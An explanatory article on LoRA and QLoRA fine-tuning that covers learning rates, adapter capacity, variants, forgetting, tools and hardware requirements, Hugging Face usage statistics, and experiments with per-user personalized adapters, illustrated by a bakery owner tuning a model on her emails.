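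The loss curves for high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning were almost the same, with loss falling linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Low-rank adapters followed the same curve at first and then fell behind, sooner at smaller ranks. Their loss kept falling after the data exceeded what the adapter could hold, but each further example helped less.

The best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A fit across 14 models gave a factor of 9.8. The best rate for LoRA changed less than twofold between rank 4 and rank 512, partly because LoRA divides $BA$ by $r$. The factor of ten is harder to explain. Schulman and colleagues tried a theory that predicts a factor equal to the model's width divided by $2\alpha$, which would be 64 for Llama 3.1 8B (width 4,096, with their $\alpha$ of 32). mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, an informal repeat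 of the experiments on a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model, also reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small datasets and that its best learning rate was around ten times higher. Anyone who reuses a full fine-tuning learning rate for LoRA will therefore tend to undertrain the adapter.

Where the adapters were placed mattered more than how many weights were trained. On Llama 3.1 8B, adapters on the attention matrices at rank 256 had 0.25 billion weights and did clearly worse than adapters on the feed-forward matrices at rank 128, which had 0.24 billion. Adding attention adapters to feed-forward ones brought no further gain. Biderman and colleagues had found much the same pattern in programming tasks. One possible reason is that, early in training, the layers with the most weights have the most influence on how learning from one example changes the predictions for another, and the feed-forward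 layers hold most of the weights. Hu and colleagues had frozen those layers, but their tasks were apparently easy enough that this did not noticeably hurt their results.

LoRA's performance also dropped more than full fine-tuning's when training used large batches, with many examples in each step, and raising the rank did not help. This should rarely affect home users, because their graphics cards only have enough memory for small batches, and both methods performed best with small batches.

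LoRA also needs less arithmetic per step. For an $N \times N$ matrix, full fine-tuning takes $3N^2$ multiplications per token: $N^2$ to compute the output, $N^2$ to pass the gradient back, and $N^2$ to compute the gradient of the matrix itself. LoRA skips the last part and adds $6Nr$ for its small matrices. With $N=4{,}096$ and $r=16$, the total is 67% of the multiplications needed for full fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to repeating the experiments with the company's training software, gives the same figure. Whether a run finishes sooner depends on the software. Hu and colleagues processed about a third more tokens per second with LoRA on GPT-3, but Biderman and colleagues found that standard LoRA implementations tended to run slower than full fine-tuning at the same batch size.

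### How much an adapter can hold

Thinking Machines Lab explains the results by how much information an adapter can store, and its figures can be used for a rough check of this explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li found in 2024, with synthetic data, that a network can store about 2 bits per weight after long training. Memorising ordinary text takes at most about 1 bit per token. A rank-256 adapter on all the large matrices of Llama-2-7B has 640 million weights, enough for about 1.3 billion bits. The 20 billion tokens that Biderman and colleagues used for continued pretraining could contain up to 15 times as much information, which would help explain why LoRA fell behind full fine-tuning there.

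The same calculation does not explain the results on the programming questions. Those came to 73 million tokens, and a rank-64 adapter with 160 million weights should hold about 320 million bits, yet rank 64 scored 8 points below full fine-tuning. The capacity estimate describes the end of very long training and may be too high for a normal run. Two models with nearly equal loss may also differ in how often their programs work, since one wrong token can break a program and barely change the average loss. The experiments also used different models and scaled $BA$ differently, so nobody can yet say which explanation is right. Schulman and colleagues treat the capacity that supervised learning needs as an open question.

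The argument is on firmer ground for reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and a program rewards the good ones. In the common family of methods called policy gradients, the update from one answer has the form

$$G = S \cdot \text{Adv}$$

where $S$ is the direction that makes the answer more likely and $\text{Adv}$, the advantage, is a single number saying how much better than expected the reward was. The model can compute $S$ from its own answer without knowing anything about the reward. Everything it learns about what the trainer wants must therefore come through $\text{Adv}$, and a number that can take $B$ different values carries at most $\log_2 B$ bits. If the advantage amounts to right or wrong, that is one bit for an answer that may run to thousands of tokens.

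Schulman and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, that gives $10{,}000 \times 32 = 320{,}000$ bits to absorb. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 3 million weights, which at 2 bits each could hold about 6 million bits, more than 18 times as many. Rank 1 reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise of such training. Larger runs on harder problems with Qwen3-8B gave similar results, and in both kinds of run the model learned to check its work and go back over mistakes.

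The bit count shows only that an adapter has enough capacity. Experiments were needed to test whether a rank-1 change can produce the right behaviour. One bit per answer is also an upper limit, and a model that never gets a problem right receives no useful signal, whatever the rank. Other kinds of reinforcement learning, such as those that train a model to predict its surroundings, may extract far more information from each attempt.

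### Variants, and the learning rate again

Since 2021 researchers have proposed dozens of changes to LoRA, most of which alter one part of $W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$. LoRA+, which Hayou, Ghosh and Yu proposed in 2024, leaves the equation alone and gives $B$ a higher learning rate than $A$. By Thinking Machines Lab's analysis, with the Adam optimiser this amounts to letting $A$ move away from its random starting values more slowly. DoRA separates the length of each column of the weight matrix from its direction:

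$$W' = m\,\frac{W+BA}{\lVert W+BA\rVert}$$

The bars stand for the length of each column, so the fraction has columns of length 1, and $m$ is a trained list of new lengths. In plain LoRA, changing a column's direction tends to change its length too. PiSSA changes the starting point by filling $B$ and $A$ with the strongest part of $W$ and freezing the rest, so training starts with the directions that matter most to the original model.

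Papers on these variants have reported large gains over plain LoRA, such as 37% on common-sense questions for DoRA. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) examined 64 such papers and found that 46 gave results at a single fixed learning rate. They then compared nine variants with plain LoRA, searching for the best learning rate for each method. On the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, all ten methods scored within 0.84 percentage points of one another. They tested four of the variants on models of 1 to 13 billion weights, where the largest gap was 1.81 points at rank 128.

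Comparing methods at a single learning rate can mislead. In one experiment that trained Gemma-3-1B on mathematics, the LoRA variant PiSSA scored 13.7% and plain LoRA 9.1% at a rate of 0.00002, but at 0.0011 PiSSA scored 15.5% and LoRA 19.8%. When each method had its own best rate, they scored 20.7% and 20.5%. PiSSA works best with smaller steps because the loss curves about ten times more sharply around its starting point than around LoRA's, so a step that suits LoRA overshoots.

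These results are good evidence against the largest claims for LoRA variants, but they don't show that all variants perform equally well. DoRA, for instance, kept a lead of about one point at rank 8. Lee and colleagues did not test LoRA+ or any model above 13 billion weights. They also mention another variant, LoRA-One, whose designers searched over learning rates and still reported a gain of about 2%. For someone with one graphics card, trying two or three learning rates will probably improve results more than switching to a new method.

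### Equal scores, different weights

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject tends to weaken abilities the model had before, which researchers call forgetting. Two models with the same score on the new task can differ in what they have forgotten. Biderman and colleagues measured forgetting with questions on common sense and school science. After continued pretraining on code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5% on these questions and the rank-256 LoRA model averaged 61.7%. After continued pretraining on mathematics, the averages were nearly equal, at 61.3% for full fine-tuning and 61.6% for LoRA.

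LoRA might forget less simply because it learns less. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, tested this by comparing RoBERTa models that had reached equal accuracy on the new task. LoRA still forgot less, so weaker learning can't be the whole explanation. The researchers then looked at how the two methods had changed the weights. Any matrix can be broken up into a sum of rank-1 pieces,

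$$W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \ldots$$

in which each $\sigma$ gives the strength of a piece and the vectors $u$ and $v$ give its directions. Full fine-tuning slightly adjusted the strongest pieces that were already there. LoRA often added strong new pieces whose directions resembled none of the original ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues call these intruder dimensions. Formally, a direction $y$ in the tuned matrix is an intruder if its cosine similarity to every original direction is below a chosen threshold (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). In LLaMA2-7B they appeared at ranks up to 256, and in a model tuned on mathematics at rank 2,048 they were gone.

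To find out whether intruders cause forgetting, the researchers weakened them after training. In one LLaMA2-7B model tuned on mathematics, they cut the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength. Accuracy on the new task fell by 0.1%, while forgetting fell by a third. Weakening original pieces of similar strength made forgetting worse. This is strong evidence that intruders cause forgetting, and the adapter seems to work nearly as well when they are weakened.

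LoRA doesn't always forget less than full fine-tuning. With a high learning rate, it built up many intruder dimensions and forgot more. It also forgot more when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the model before starting the next, because every task added its own intruder dimensions. The bakery's owner would do better to keep separate adapters for her emails and her newsletter than to merge one and train the other on top.

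More recent results are also mixed. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that plain LoRA still lost a good deal of its earlier ability, and that penalising changes to directions important for that ability reduced the loss by about 4 percentage points. Stronger penalties slowed learning. In one comparison in *Least but not Last* (2026), LoRA and full fine-tuning both scored about 93% on the new task, but LoRA forgot slightly more, 6.6 against 5.3 on the paper's scale. A variant called MiLoRA, which starts the adapter from the weakest part of $W$, scored 93.4% and forgot only 2.1. In another of the paper's comparisons, LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning. If the model has to stay good at other things, the choice of variant may therefore matter even when scores on the new task are similar. None of these tests measured refusals, so they can't show how well safety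 training survives either method.

### Style, behaviour and new facts

Studies comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning disagree mostly because they differ in how much the model has to learn and how well the researchers tuned each method. LoRA generally matches full fine-tuning when the set of examples is modest, the adapters are on all the large matrices and the learning rate is suitable. It falls behind when the data run to billions of tokens, and it may fall behind with less data when the task is programming and the rank is ordinary.

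Teaching a model a style should need very little capacity. If the bakery's owner has 400 old replies of about 100 tokens each, they hold at most around 40,000 bits, which would fit easily in a rank-1 adapter. Her results will depend much more on whether the replies are good examples of how she writes. Dettmers and colleagues found that about 9,000 well-chosen conversations produced a better chatbot than 450,000 examples from FLAN v2, a larger collection of tasks. With GPT-4 judging answers to 80 prompts, LLaMA 65B reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score when tuned on the conversations and 48.4% when tuned on FLAN v2. GPT-4 is an imperfect judge that favours whichever answer comes first, but the gap is far too wide for this bias to explain.

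On the general knowledge test, the order was reversed. The FLAN v2 model scored 63.9%, the conversation model 62.2%, and the untuned original 63.4%. Training had greatly changed how the model answered but had little effect on its knowledge. Other behaviour the model can already produce should likewise need only a small adapter.

New facts are harder to judge, because none of these experiments trained a model on a list of facts and then tested its recall. A price list would easily fit in an adapter, but the model might not recall a price every time a customer asks. For a whole field of knowledge, the nearest comparison is continued pretraining, where full fine-tuning was clearly better than LoRA. A tuned model can also sound just as sure when it doesn't know the answer as when it does. Guanaco, the chatbot that Dettmers and colleagues trained on conversations, correctly named the capital of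 Zambia. When they asked for the birth year of the singer who had popularised an obscure song, it confidently named the wrong singer and gave that singer's birth year.

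## The record of tools, open models and uploads since 2021

Microsoft published its LoRA code in June 2021, alongside the paper by Hu and colleagues, but for almost two years few people had a use for it at home. A programmer had to edit each model's code by hand to replace its ordinary layers with LoRA versions. There were also few good models to adapt, since GPT-3, the strongest model in the paper, ran only on company servers, and most downloadable models were poor at conversation.

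### Ten weeks in early 2023

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a torrent of the weights on the message board 4chan, and from then on anyone could get a strong base model without asking Meta.

LLaMA could continue a text but was not trained to follow instructions. On 13 March a group at Stanford University released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA 7B made by full fine-tuning on 52,000 instructions with answers. The group generated these examples with an OpenAI model for less than 500 dollars. Training took three hours on eight data-centre cards with 80 GB of memory each, which the group estimated would cost under 100 dollars to rent.

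Within days a programmer named Eric Wang published Alpaca-LoRA, which repeated Alpaca's training with an adapter. According to his notes, the training finished within hours on a single RTX 4090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory. The run showed that the training fitted on a home card, but the few sample answers Wang printed beside Alpaca's were weak evidence that the result was as good.

In early May 2023 the newsletter SemiAnalysis published an internal Google memo titled "We Have No Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". Its author argued that open models were catching up with Google's and that the company should take LoRA more seriously. People could train an adapter in hours and build on one another's improvements, the author wrote, while a company that retrained a giant model from scratch lost its earlier tuning.

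The memo was one employee's opinion, and part of its evidence was a chart of GPT-4's ratings of other chatbots' answers. Adapters could quickly help open models match the style of stronger chatbots, but the tests by Dettmers and colleagues suggest that the models' knowledge still came from Meta's pretraining. In July Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download under a licence that allowed most commercial use, so home users no longer had to rely on leaked files.

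### What the software took over

Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing models, released a library, PEFT, in February 2023. It attaches adapters to many model designs without changing the model's code, and saves them as separate files. Tim Dettmers started a second library, bitsandbytes, which handles the compressed weights and the low-memory optimisers. A third, TRL, runs the training, from feeding in the examples to updating the adapter.

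Someone who uses the three together writes very little code. In Hugging Face's guide to repeating Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, eight Python statements are enough to train an adapter for a 3-billion-weight Qwen model. Three load the libraries, and the rest specify the data, rank, training settings and model, and start the run.

Axolotl and LLaMA-Factory, both from 2023, removed even that much programming. The user fills in a settings file, and LLaMA-Factory also offers a browser page with menus and buttons. Unsloth, which the brothers Daniel and Michael Han released late that year, aims to make fine-tuning faster and use less memory. Its developers worked out the backward pass by hand for common model designs, and the tutorial site Machine Learning Plus repeats their figures of two to five times the speed and up to 70% less memory. These figures depend on the baseline, and the gap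 would be smaller against a well-configured standard run. Unsloth now has a graphical version, Unsloth Studio, which needs no code. It supports more than 500 models, according to Geeky Gadgets, a site that earns commission on some of its links.

Most of this software was developed mainly for Nvidia's cards. Apple released its own library, MLX, in December 2023. On recent Macs the processor and graphics hardware share memory, so a Mac with 64 GB can train a model too large for any 24 GB card, though usually more slowly. AMD publishes a guide to using Unsloth for small LoRA runs on its hardware. Support for other hardware is still uneven. *An Edge-First Generalized LLM LoRA Fine-Tuning Framework for Heterogeneous GPUs*, a post by developers who offer an alternative, argues that practical LoRA software works on only a limited set of GPU designs and leaves out most phones.

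The user also needs a program to run the finished model. Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp in March 2023, days after the LLaMA leak, and it soon ran compressed models on ordinary laptops. Ollama, which followed that summer, can run a model with one command. *Running a Local LLM on a Consumer GPU 8GB VRAM* (2026) describes choosing llama.cpp and building it from source on a gaming laptop to run Qwen3.5-9B, compressed to an average of 5.32 bits per weight, or about 6 GB. Running a model takes far less memory than training it, so many more people can use an adapter than can make one.

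### Which models fit which cards

Soup's developers, whose free training program appeared in 2026, publish a table of the largest models that fit on common graphics cards with QLoRA. The version below adds two final columns, which show the size of the weights at 4.13 bits per weight and the memory that remains.

| Card memory | Largest model | Compressed weights | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | about 7 billion weights | 3.6 GB | 4.4 GB |
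| 16 GB | about 14 billion | 7.2 GB | 8.8 GB |
| 24 GB | about 34 billion | 17.6 GB | 6.4 GB |
| 48 GB | about 70 billion | 36.1 GB | 11.9 GB |

The 16 GB row agrees with Islam's measurements, but the rows for 8 GB and 24 GB look optimistic. On an 8 GB card the user would have to process fewer texts at a time than Islam did, and the 33-billion-weight model that Dettmers and colleagues tuned did not quite fit in 24 GB. The rental company behind *Unsloth 2x Faster Fine-tuning* allows about 10 GB for a 7-billion-weight model, which is more than Soup allows.

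For a 70-billion-weight model, Unsloth's developers list 41 GB of GPU memory with QLoRA and 164 GB with LoRA on 16-bit weights. The largest model they list has 405 billion weights and needs 237 GB even with QLoRA. They call these figures the absolute minimum and say some models need more. A 48 GB card is professional equipment, but since March 2024 hobbyists have been able to train a 70-billion-weight model on two 24 GB gaming cards, using software released by the research company Answer.AI.

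All these tables sort by model size, but a long training text can fill the card's memory just as easily. *Long-Context Fine-Tuning with Limited VRAM* (Fedosov, Sazhin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with QLoRA, an 8-billion-weight Qwen model and a 16 GB card. Its method splits a long text into segments and keeps only the current one fully in VRAM. It moves the stored results for earlier segments to ordinary memory or disk, and fetches back a limited number of earlier tokens when needed. The drawback is that training no longer passes gradients back into the earlier segments. This matters to someone who tunes a model on whole novels, but the bakery's owner can ignore it because her emails run to only a few hundred tokens.

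### An 8-billion-weight model on a 4 GB laptop card

In August 2026 Soup's developer, Alpamys Makazhan, reported that he had tuned Llama 3.1 8B on a laptop with a 4 GB graphics card, half the smallest size in his table. LoRA reads the frozen weights at every step but never changes them, so they don't all have to be on the card at once. His program keeps the 4-bit model in the computer's ordinary memory and copies each layer to the card just before it is needed. Makazhan gives a peak memory use of 3.32 GB and a speed of 119.6 tokens a second in his Product Hunt launch notice, *Soup CLI*.

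The memory figure is plausible. The model's input and output matrices stay on the card and take 2.1 GB at 16 bits, and one compressed layer adds just over 0.1 GB. That leaves about 1.1 GB for the adapter, the activations and the scores for each token, which should be enough if the texts are short.

At that speed, it would take a week to train once through the 73 million tokens of programming questions that Biderman and colleagues used. A few hundred emails would take well under an hour. Makazhan reports that Soup ran 2.93 times as fast as DeepSpeed ZeRO-3, established software that can also keep weights off the card, on the same laptop and with 9.7 times less memory. Ordinary training is faster when the model fits on the card. Makazhan measured it at 1.43 times the speed of his method for a model with half a billion weights.

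Nobody else appears to have published a check of the result, and the program has had serious faults. Adapters trained this way with version 0.72.0 had no effect, because the program saved them under the wrong internal names and other software then loaded the untuned model without reporting an error. A commenter on Product Hunt mentions another bug that Makazhan disclosed, in which the gradients were wrong above a certain layer size while the loss curve still looked normal. He has corrected the first fault, and he publishes his failed runs along with the successful ones, which makes the claim easier to trust. He says he lacks the hardware to test much beyond a single laptop.

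A year earlier, *Practical Offloading for Fine-Tuning LLM on Commodity GPU via Learned Sparse Projectors* reported tuning a model of 1.3 billion weights on a 4 GB laptop card and one of 6.7 billion on a 24 GB card. That method compresses the data that pass between the card and the main processor and does not rely on a frozen 4-bit model, so the two results are not directly comparable. Both methods depend on ordinary memory, which is cheaper than VRAM but much slower to access.

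### From 400 emails to a working adapter

With a program like Soup, the bakery's owner would start by putting her 400 old emails in a text file, each with the reply she sent. Most of her effort should probably go into preparing this file. She would take out customers' names and addresses, and drop the replies she wrote in a hurry and wouldn't want repeated.

Next she picks a base model. If she wants Llama 3.1 8B, she has to accept Meta's licence on Hugging Face before she can download it. She enters the model's name and the location of her file in a settings template that Soup supplies. The template keeps back a tenth of the examples, 40 emails, for checking, and the model trains on the other 360 three times.

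The template's learning rate is 0.00002, a tenth of the 0.0002 that Hugging Face's guide uses for a similar run. The lower rate is closer to what suits full fine-tuning and may leave the adapter undertrained. If the first run hardly changes how the model writes, she should raise the rate before concluding that her emails are the problem.

Training produces an adapter file, which would be about 84 MB at rank 16 on all the large matrices. This is close to the 100 MB that Machine Learning Plus tells readers to expect. She can now chat with the model and, better, give it the 40 emails left out of training and compare its replies with her own. If she is satisfied, two more commands merge the adapter into the base model and compress the result to a file of about 5 GB. Ollama can run that file on her shop computer without an internet connection.

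She could also rent the hardware. In October 2025 Thinking Machines Lab opened Tinker, a fine-tuning service. The customer writes the training program, the company's cluster does the calculations, and the customer can download the finished adapter. Tinker trains adapters instead of whole models, which lets many customers share the same machines. The largest model available at launch was a Qwen model with 235 billion weights, far too large for a home graphics card. As with other paid fine-tuning services, the customer has to send the training examples to the company.

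### Counts of uploads and downloads

Hugging Face's website is the best public record of what people do with these tools. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the descriptions of all 1.86 million models then on the site and used uploaders' labels to work out which model came from which. They found 191,072 links between a model and a fine-tuned version of it. By September 2026 the site held more than 3 million models.

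The families vary widely in shape. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct descendants, 13 were compressed copies and five were fine-tuned versions, and all later generations came from two of the fine-tuned versions. People rarely build further on adapters and compressed copies. The model with the most direct descendants on the site generates images, not text.

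Documentation gets worse with each generation of derived models. A derived model's description is on average about half as long as its parent's, and software wrote at least part of the description for about 30% of derived models. In 15% of the 320,065 cases that Laufer and colleagues examined, the derived model also carried a different licence from its parent, usually a more permissive one. Google's Gemma licence restricts certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the terms. Yet when a Gemma derivative's licence changed, it was most often to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain neither condition. Some uploaders have probably broken the original terms, perhaps without reading them.

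An upload doesn't mean that anyone uses the model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of the nine researchers work at Hugging Face, which gave them better data than outsiders have. They left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total, which removed about a million of the 1.88 million models but only 2.4% of downloads.

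Downloads have shifted from companies' models towards individuals' models. Among the most popular models, which make up about half of all downloads, companies' models drew 69% of downloads up to 2022 and 37% in 2025, while the share for unaffiliated users' models rose from 17% to 39%. In the same sample, models made with LoRA and similar methods rose from 0.7% of downloads to 8.8%, and compressed models from almost nothing to 12.2%.

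The most downloaded model, by the measure Longpre and colleagues prefer, is a tool that finds faces and hands in generated pictures so that other software can repair them. Half of all downloads in 2025 were of models with 406 million weights or fewer, far smaller than the ones people tune for conversation. The average downloaded model had 20.8 billion weights, because a minority of users download very large models. The 39% is therefore not the share of people who tune chatbots at home.

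Downloads are also hard to count accurately. Some software fetches old models automatically each time someone tests it, so Longpre and colleagues counted each user once a day and, for most comparisons, only downloads within a year of a model's release. Laufer and colleagues used the site's ordinary figures, and their most downloaded model was a different one, a filter for explicit images. The counts for training software have the same weakness. On Peerlist, Makazhan gives a figure of 78,000 downloads for Soup, but one user who reinstalls the program or runs it on rented machines can add dozens.

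Private use leaves almost no trace. If the bakery's owner downloads Llama once, trains an adapter and keeps it on her shop computer, the site records one download of Llama and nothing about the adapter. A hobbyist who uploads 50 failed experiments adds 50 models to the count. The number of uploads could therefore be far above or far below the number of people who have tuned a model, and it doesn't show what the unpublished adapters do. The site also can't track files that people share by other means, as they did with LLaMA in 2023.

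### Cost, skill, data and dependence

Longpre and colleagues describe the period that began in late 2022, when people started making LoRA adapters in large numbers, as a "dramatic democratization" of AI development. The description fits the cost of fine-tuning well. Many gamers already own a graphics card that can fine-tune a small model, and *Unsloth 2x Faster Fine-tuning* lists a rented RTX 4090 at 0.50 to 2 dollars a day. These are the rental company's advertised prices, but a hobbyist could afford even several times as much. Pretraining a strong base model still costs far more than any individual can afford.

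Fine-tuning takes less skill than before, though mainly in getting a run to start. A settings file replaces the programming, but it doesn't show whether the result is any good. Anyone who watched only the loss would have missed that Soup's adapters were inert. Lee and colleagues found that even researchers often don't search for a good learning rate.

People who want a model to copy their own writing style can usually train it on their old emails. To teach it a skill they don't have, they need examples from someone else. Alpaca, the Stanford project that made home fine-tuning famous, used one company's weights and got its examples from a model made by another, OpenAI. OpenAI's terms forbade customers to use the model's answers to develop competing models, and the Stanford group gave this as one reason for restricting Alpaca to non-commercial use.

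The main suppliers of open models have changed, but users still depend on a few of them, if somewhat less than before. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40 to 60% of downloads. Their share then fell steeply, but in the year to August 2025 two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Qwen, together accounted for 14%, and concentration began to rise again. More than a fifth of downloads that year went to three groups that mostly repackage other people's models, usually in compressed form. Longpre and colleagues note that these downloads can be credited either to the repackager or to the maker of the original model. The market looks more concentrated when they are credited to the original makers.

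A base-model maker can stop publishing new models or tighten the licence. If the bakery's owner then switched to another maker's model, she would have to train a new adapter, though she could reuse her emails. Users also know less about the models they build on, since the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

Nearly all these files sit on the website of one company, Hugging Face. On 3 September 2026 Nvidia, the largest maker of the chips that train AI models, agreed to buy it for 12.93 billion dollars. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'* breaks this down into 11.9 billion for the company and about 1 billion to retain its staff. Lilly (2026) writes in *It's Official* that Hugging Face had turned down a 500-million-dollar investment from Nvidia a year earlier, and that its chief executive had called concentration of power the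 biggest risk in AI.

Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open to every model builder and not to require its own chips. Critics cited in The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) say the company could keep that promise and still make models run fastest on its own hardware. That would make home users more dependent on Nvidia, whose cards already work best with most of their training software.

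Nvidia has not completed its purchase of Hugging Face, but expects to do so in the first half of 2027. US Department of Justice officials have asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two unnamed people cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The inquiry may lead to nothing. The site's owner will decide which models and adapters it hosts and which it removes.

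## Experiments with models tuned to one person

The bakery's owner can afford to train an adapter on her emails, but the result won't necessarily suit her better than the original model. Much depends on what she wants the model to learn. She may want it to learn her style and format, such as short paragraphs and no exclamation marks. She may also want it to learn facts about her, such as that she closes on Mondays and her nephew does the deliveries, or her values and preferences, such as which complaints deserve a refund and how readily the model should contradict her. Training that teaches the model one of these may not teach it the others.

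Most experiments use LaMP, a benchmark that pairs each test question with records of the same person's past behaviour. Its writing tasks, which cover headlines, titles for scholarly papers and paraphrased tweets, mainly test style. Guessing which of two papers a researcher cited tests knowledge of that researcher's interests. Tagging movies, sorting news and predicting product ratings test habits and tastes. LaMP has no questions about politics or religion, or about when a model should disagree with its user.

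### One adapter for each user

In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) gave each person a private adapter. They first trained Llama-2-7B on each task with other people's records, so that it could produce the right kind of output, such as a movie tag or a paper title. Then, for each of the 100 people with the longest histories in each task, they trained a LoRA adapter on that person's records alone. They call the method One PEFT Per User (OPPU). PEFT, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is the family of methods that includes LoRA.

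The table compares private adapters with retrieval, which here means pasting the person's four most similar records into the prompt. Ratings are scored by average error in stars, so lower is better. The three writing tasks use ROUGE-1, which measures from 0 to 1 how many words the output shares with what the person wrote.

| Task | Nothing personal | Retrieval | Private adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
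| Citations | 65.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% | 72.3% |
| News categories | 78.7% | 83.2% | 81.0% | 83.8% |
| Movie tags | 47.8% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 64.5% |
| Product ratings (error) | 0.223 | 0.232 | 0.179 | 0.223 |
| Headlines | 0.186 | 0.198 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
| Paper titles | 0.476 | 0.499 | 0.519 | 0.526 |
| Tweets | 0.527 | 0.562 | 0.539 | 0.581 |

The adapter beat the impersonal model on all seven tasks, but retrieval alone beat the adapter alone on five of them, and combining the two was usually best. Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, found a much wider gap between the two methods. On average, retrieval improved on an impersonal model by about 15%, per-user fine-tuning by about 1%, and the two together by about 16%.

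Tan and colleagues also tested a method similar to the memory feature of commercial chatbots. A language model summarised each person's history in a short profile, which was added to every prompt. The profile raised citation accuracy to 75.6%, well above the adapter's, but it also raised the average rating error to 0.321 stars. Combining the profile with one retrieved record and an adapter raised citation accuracy to 79.7% and reduced the rating error to 0.143 stars.

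Some of these gains rest on very few questions. There were 123 citation questions for the 100 users, so the adapter's improvement from 65.9% to 68.3% amounts to three more correct answers. On the 112 rating questions, the adapter reduced the total error from 25 stars to 20. The 12-point gain on movie tags seems much more reliable because it comes from 3,302 questions.

Adapters have a clearer advantage over retrieval when a person's history contains nothing similar to the new request. To test this, the researchers kept only the 100 least relevant records for each question. Retrieval scored 0.475 on paper titles, no better than the impersonal model's 0.476, while a private adapter trained on the same records scored 0.493. The adapter had apparently learned some of the writer's general habits.

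### A few heavy users

Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, repeated the experiment with a model of 3 billion weights, each stored in 4 bits. Private adapters helped substantially only with movie tags, where accuracy rose from 36.1% to 48.8%. Scores rose by 0.6 points for news categories and by 0.001 on the ROUGE scale for headlines, and fell slightly for paper titles and tweets.

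Even the movie gain of 12.7 points fell to 3.0 when Geyko and colleagues averaged it by person instead of by question, because people who tagged hundreds of movies no longer dominated the result. People with fewer than 100 records gained between 0 and 4 points on average, while the eight people with 100 or more gained 17. The original experiment used the same heavy users, so its large movie gain probably also depends heavily on a few of them.

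To check whether the gain was personal, the researchers also trained each user's adapter on somebody else's history. This still added 1.2 points over all questions, or 1.0 per person. Most of the improvement therefore came from the person's own records, but for a typical user the personal part was only about 2 points.

Learning the task from other people's data mattered far more. In a separate test on a broader group of users, the untuned model tagged 13.6% of movies correctly. Retrieval alone raised this to 27.8%, and an adapter trained only on many other users' records raised it to 46.8%. Adding retrieval to that adapter brought the score to 54.7%. The bakery's owner has no collection of other bakers' emails, so the model would have to learn both how to answer a customer and how she does it from her own 400 emails.

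An iPhone 17 Pro trained the movie adapters in a median of three minutes each, and they performed about as well as adapters trained on a server. Training on longer texts took more time and power. A history of 405 product reviews took 1 hour 45 minutes and used about half a battery charge, and a history of 987 reviews drained a full battery before training finished.

### How overfitting shows

The median movie history had 36 records, while a private adapter can have millions of weights. With so little data, a model can overfit, meaning it learns the particular examples instead of the pattern behind them. The usual sign is that the loss keeps falling on the training examples but starts to rise on examples left out of training. The bakery's model might greet a new customer by an old customer's name, or confirm a wedding cake order that nobody placed.

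Overfitting can make a tuned model score lower on a benchmark than the untuned one. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, found such drops when they trained private adapters for a 7-billion-weight Qwen model. ROUGE-1 fell from 0.376 to 0.353 on tweet paraphrasing and from 0.283 to 0.208 on writing longer posts on a topic. Overfitting may not be the only cause, because the tweet histories contain no examples of paraphrasing, so the training task differs slightly from the test. Training on emails paired with replies avoids this problem.

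The bakery's owner can test the adapter fairly on the 40 emails she holds back. She could answer them with the original model and with the adapter, each with and without a few similar old emails in the prompt. If the original model with old emails in the prompt does as well as the adapter, she can skip the training.

### Sharing parts and generating whole adapters

If a typical person supplies too little data, other people's data might make up for it. The survey *Personalization of Large Language Models* (2024) describes Per-Pcs, in which users share pieces of their adapters and each new user assembles a set from them. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) describes another method, PROPER, which combines adapters for the whole population, for groups and for individuals.

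Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, tested how much of a private adapter is specific to its user. They took the 32 most common directions of change from one group of users' adapters, which made up 0.8% of the possible directions. Between 54% and 68% of the change in other users' adapters lay along these directions, compared with 0.8% for random directions.

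Their own method, LINEUP, therefore keeps almost everything in common. It learns a bank of 32 small low-rank changes from many users. A new user's history selects candidates from the bank, and each request mixes a few of them:

$$D = \sum_k w_k F_k$$

Here $F_k$ is a shared change, $w_k$ its strength for this user and this request, and $D$ the combined change to a weight matrix. The only thing trained for the individual is a list $c_u$ of eight numbers, which adjusts the model's intermediate results $h$ through a shared matrix $V$:

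$$h' = h + Vc_u$$

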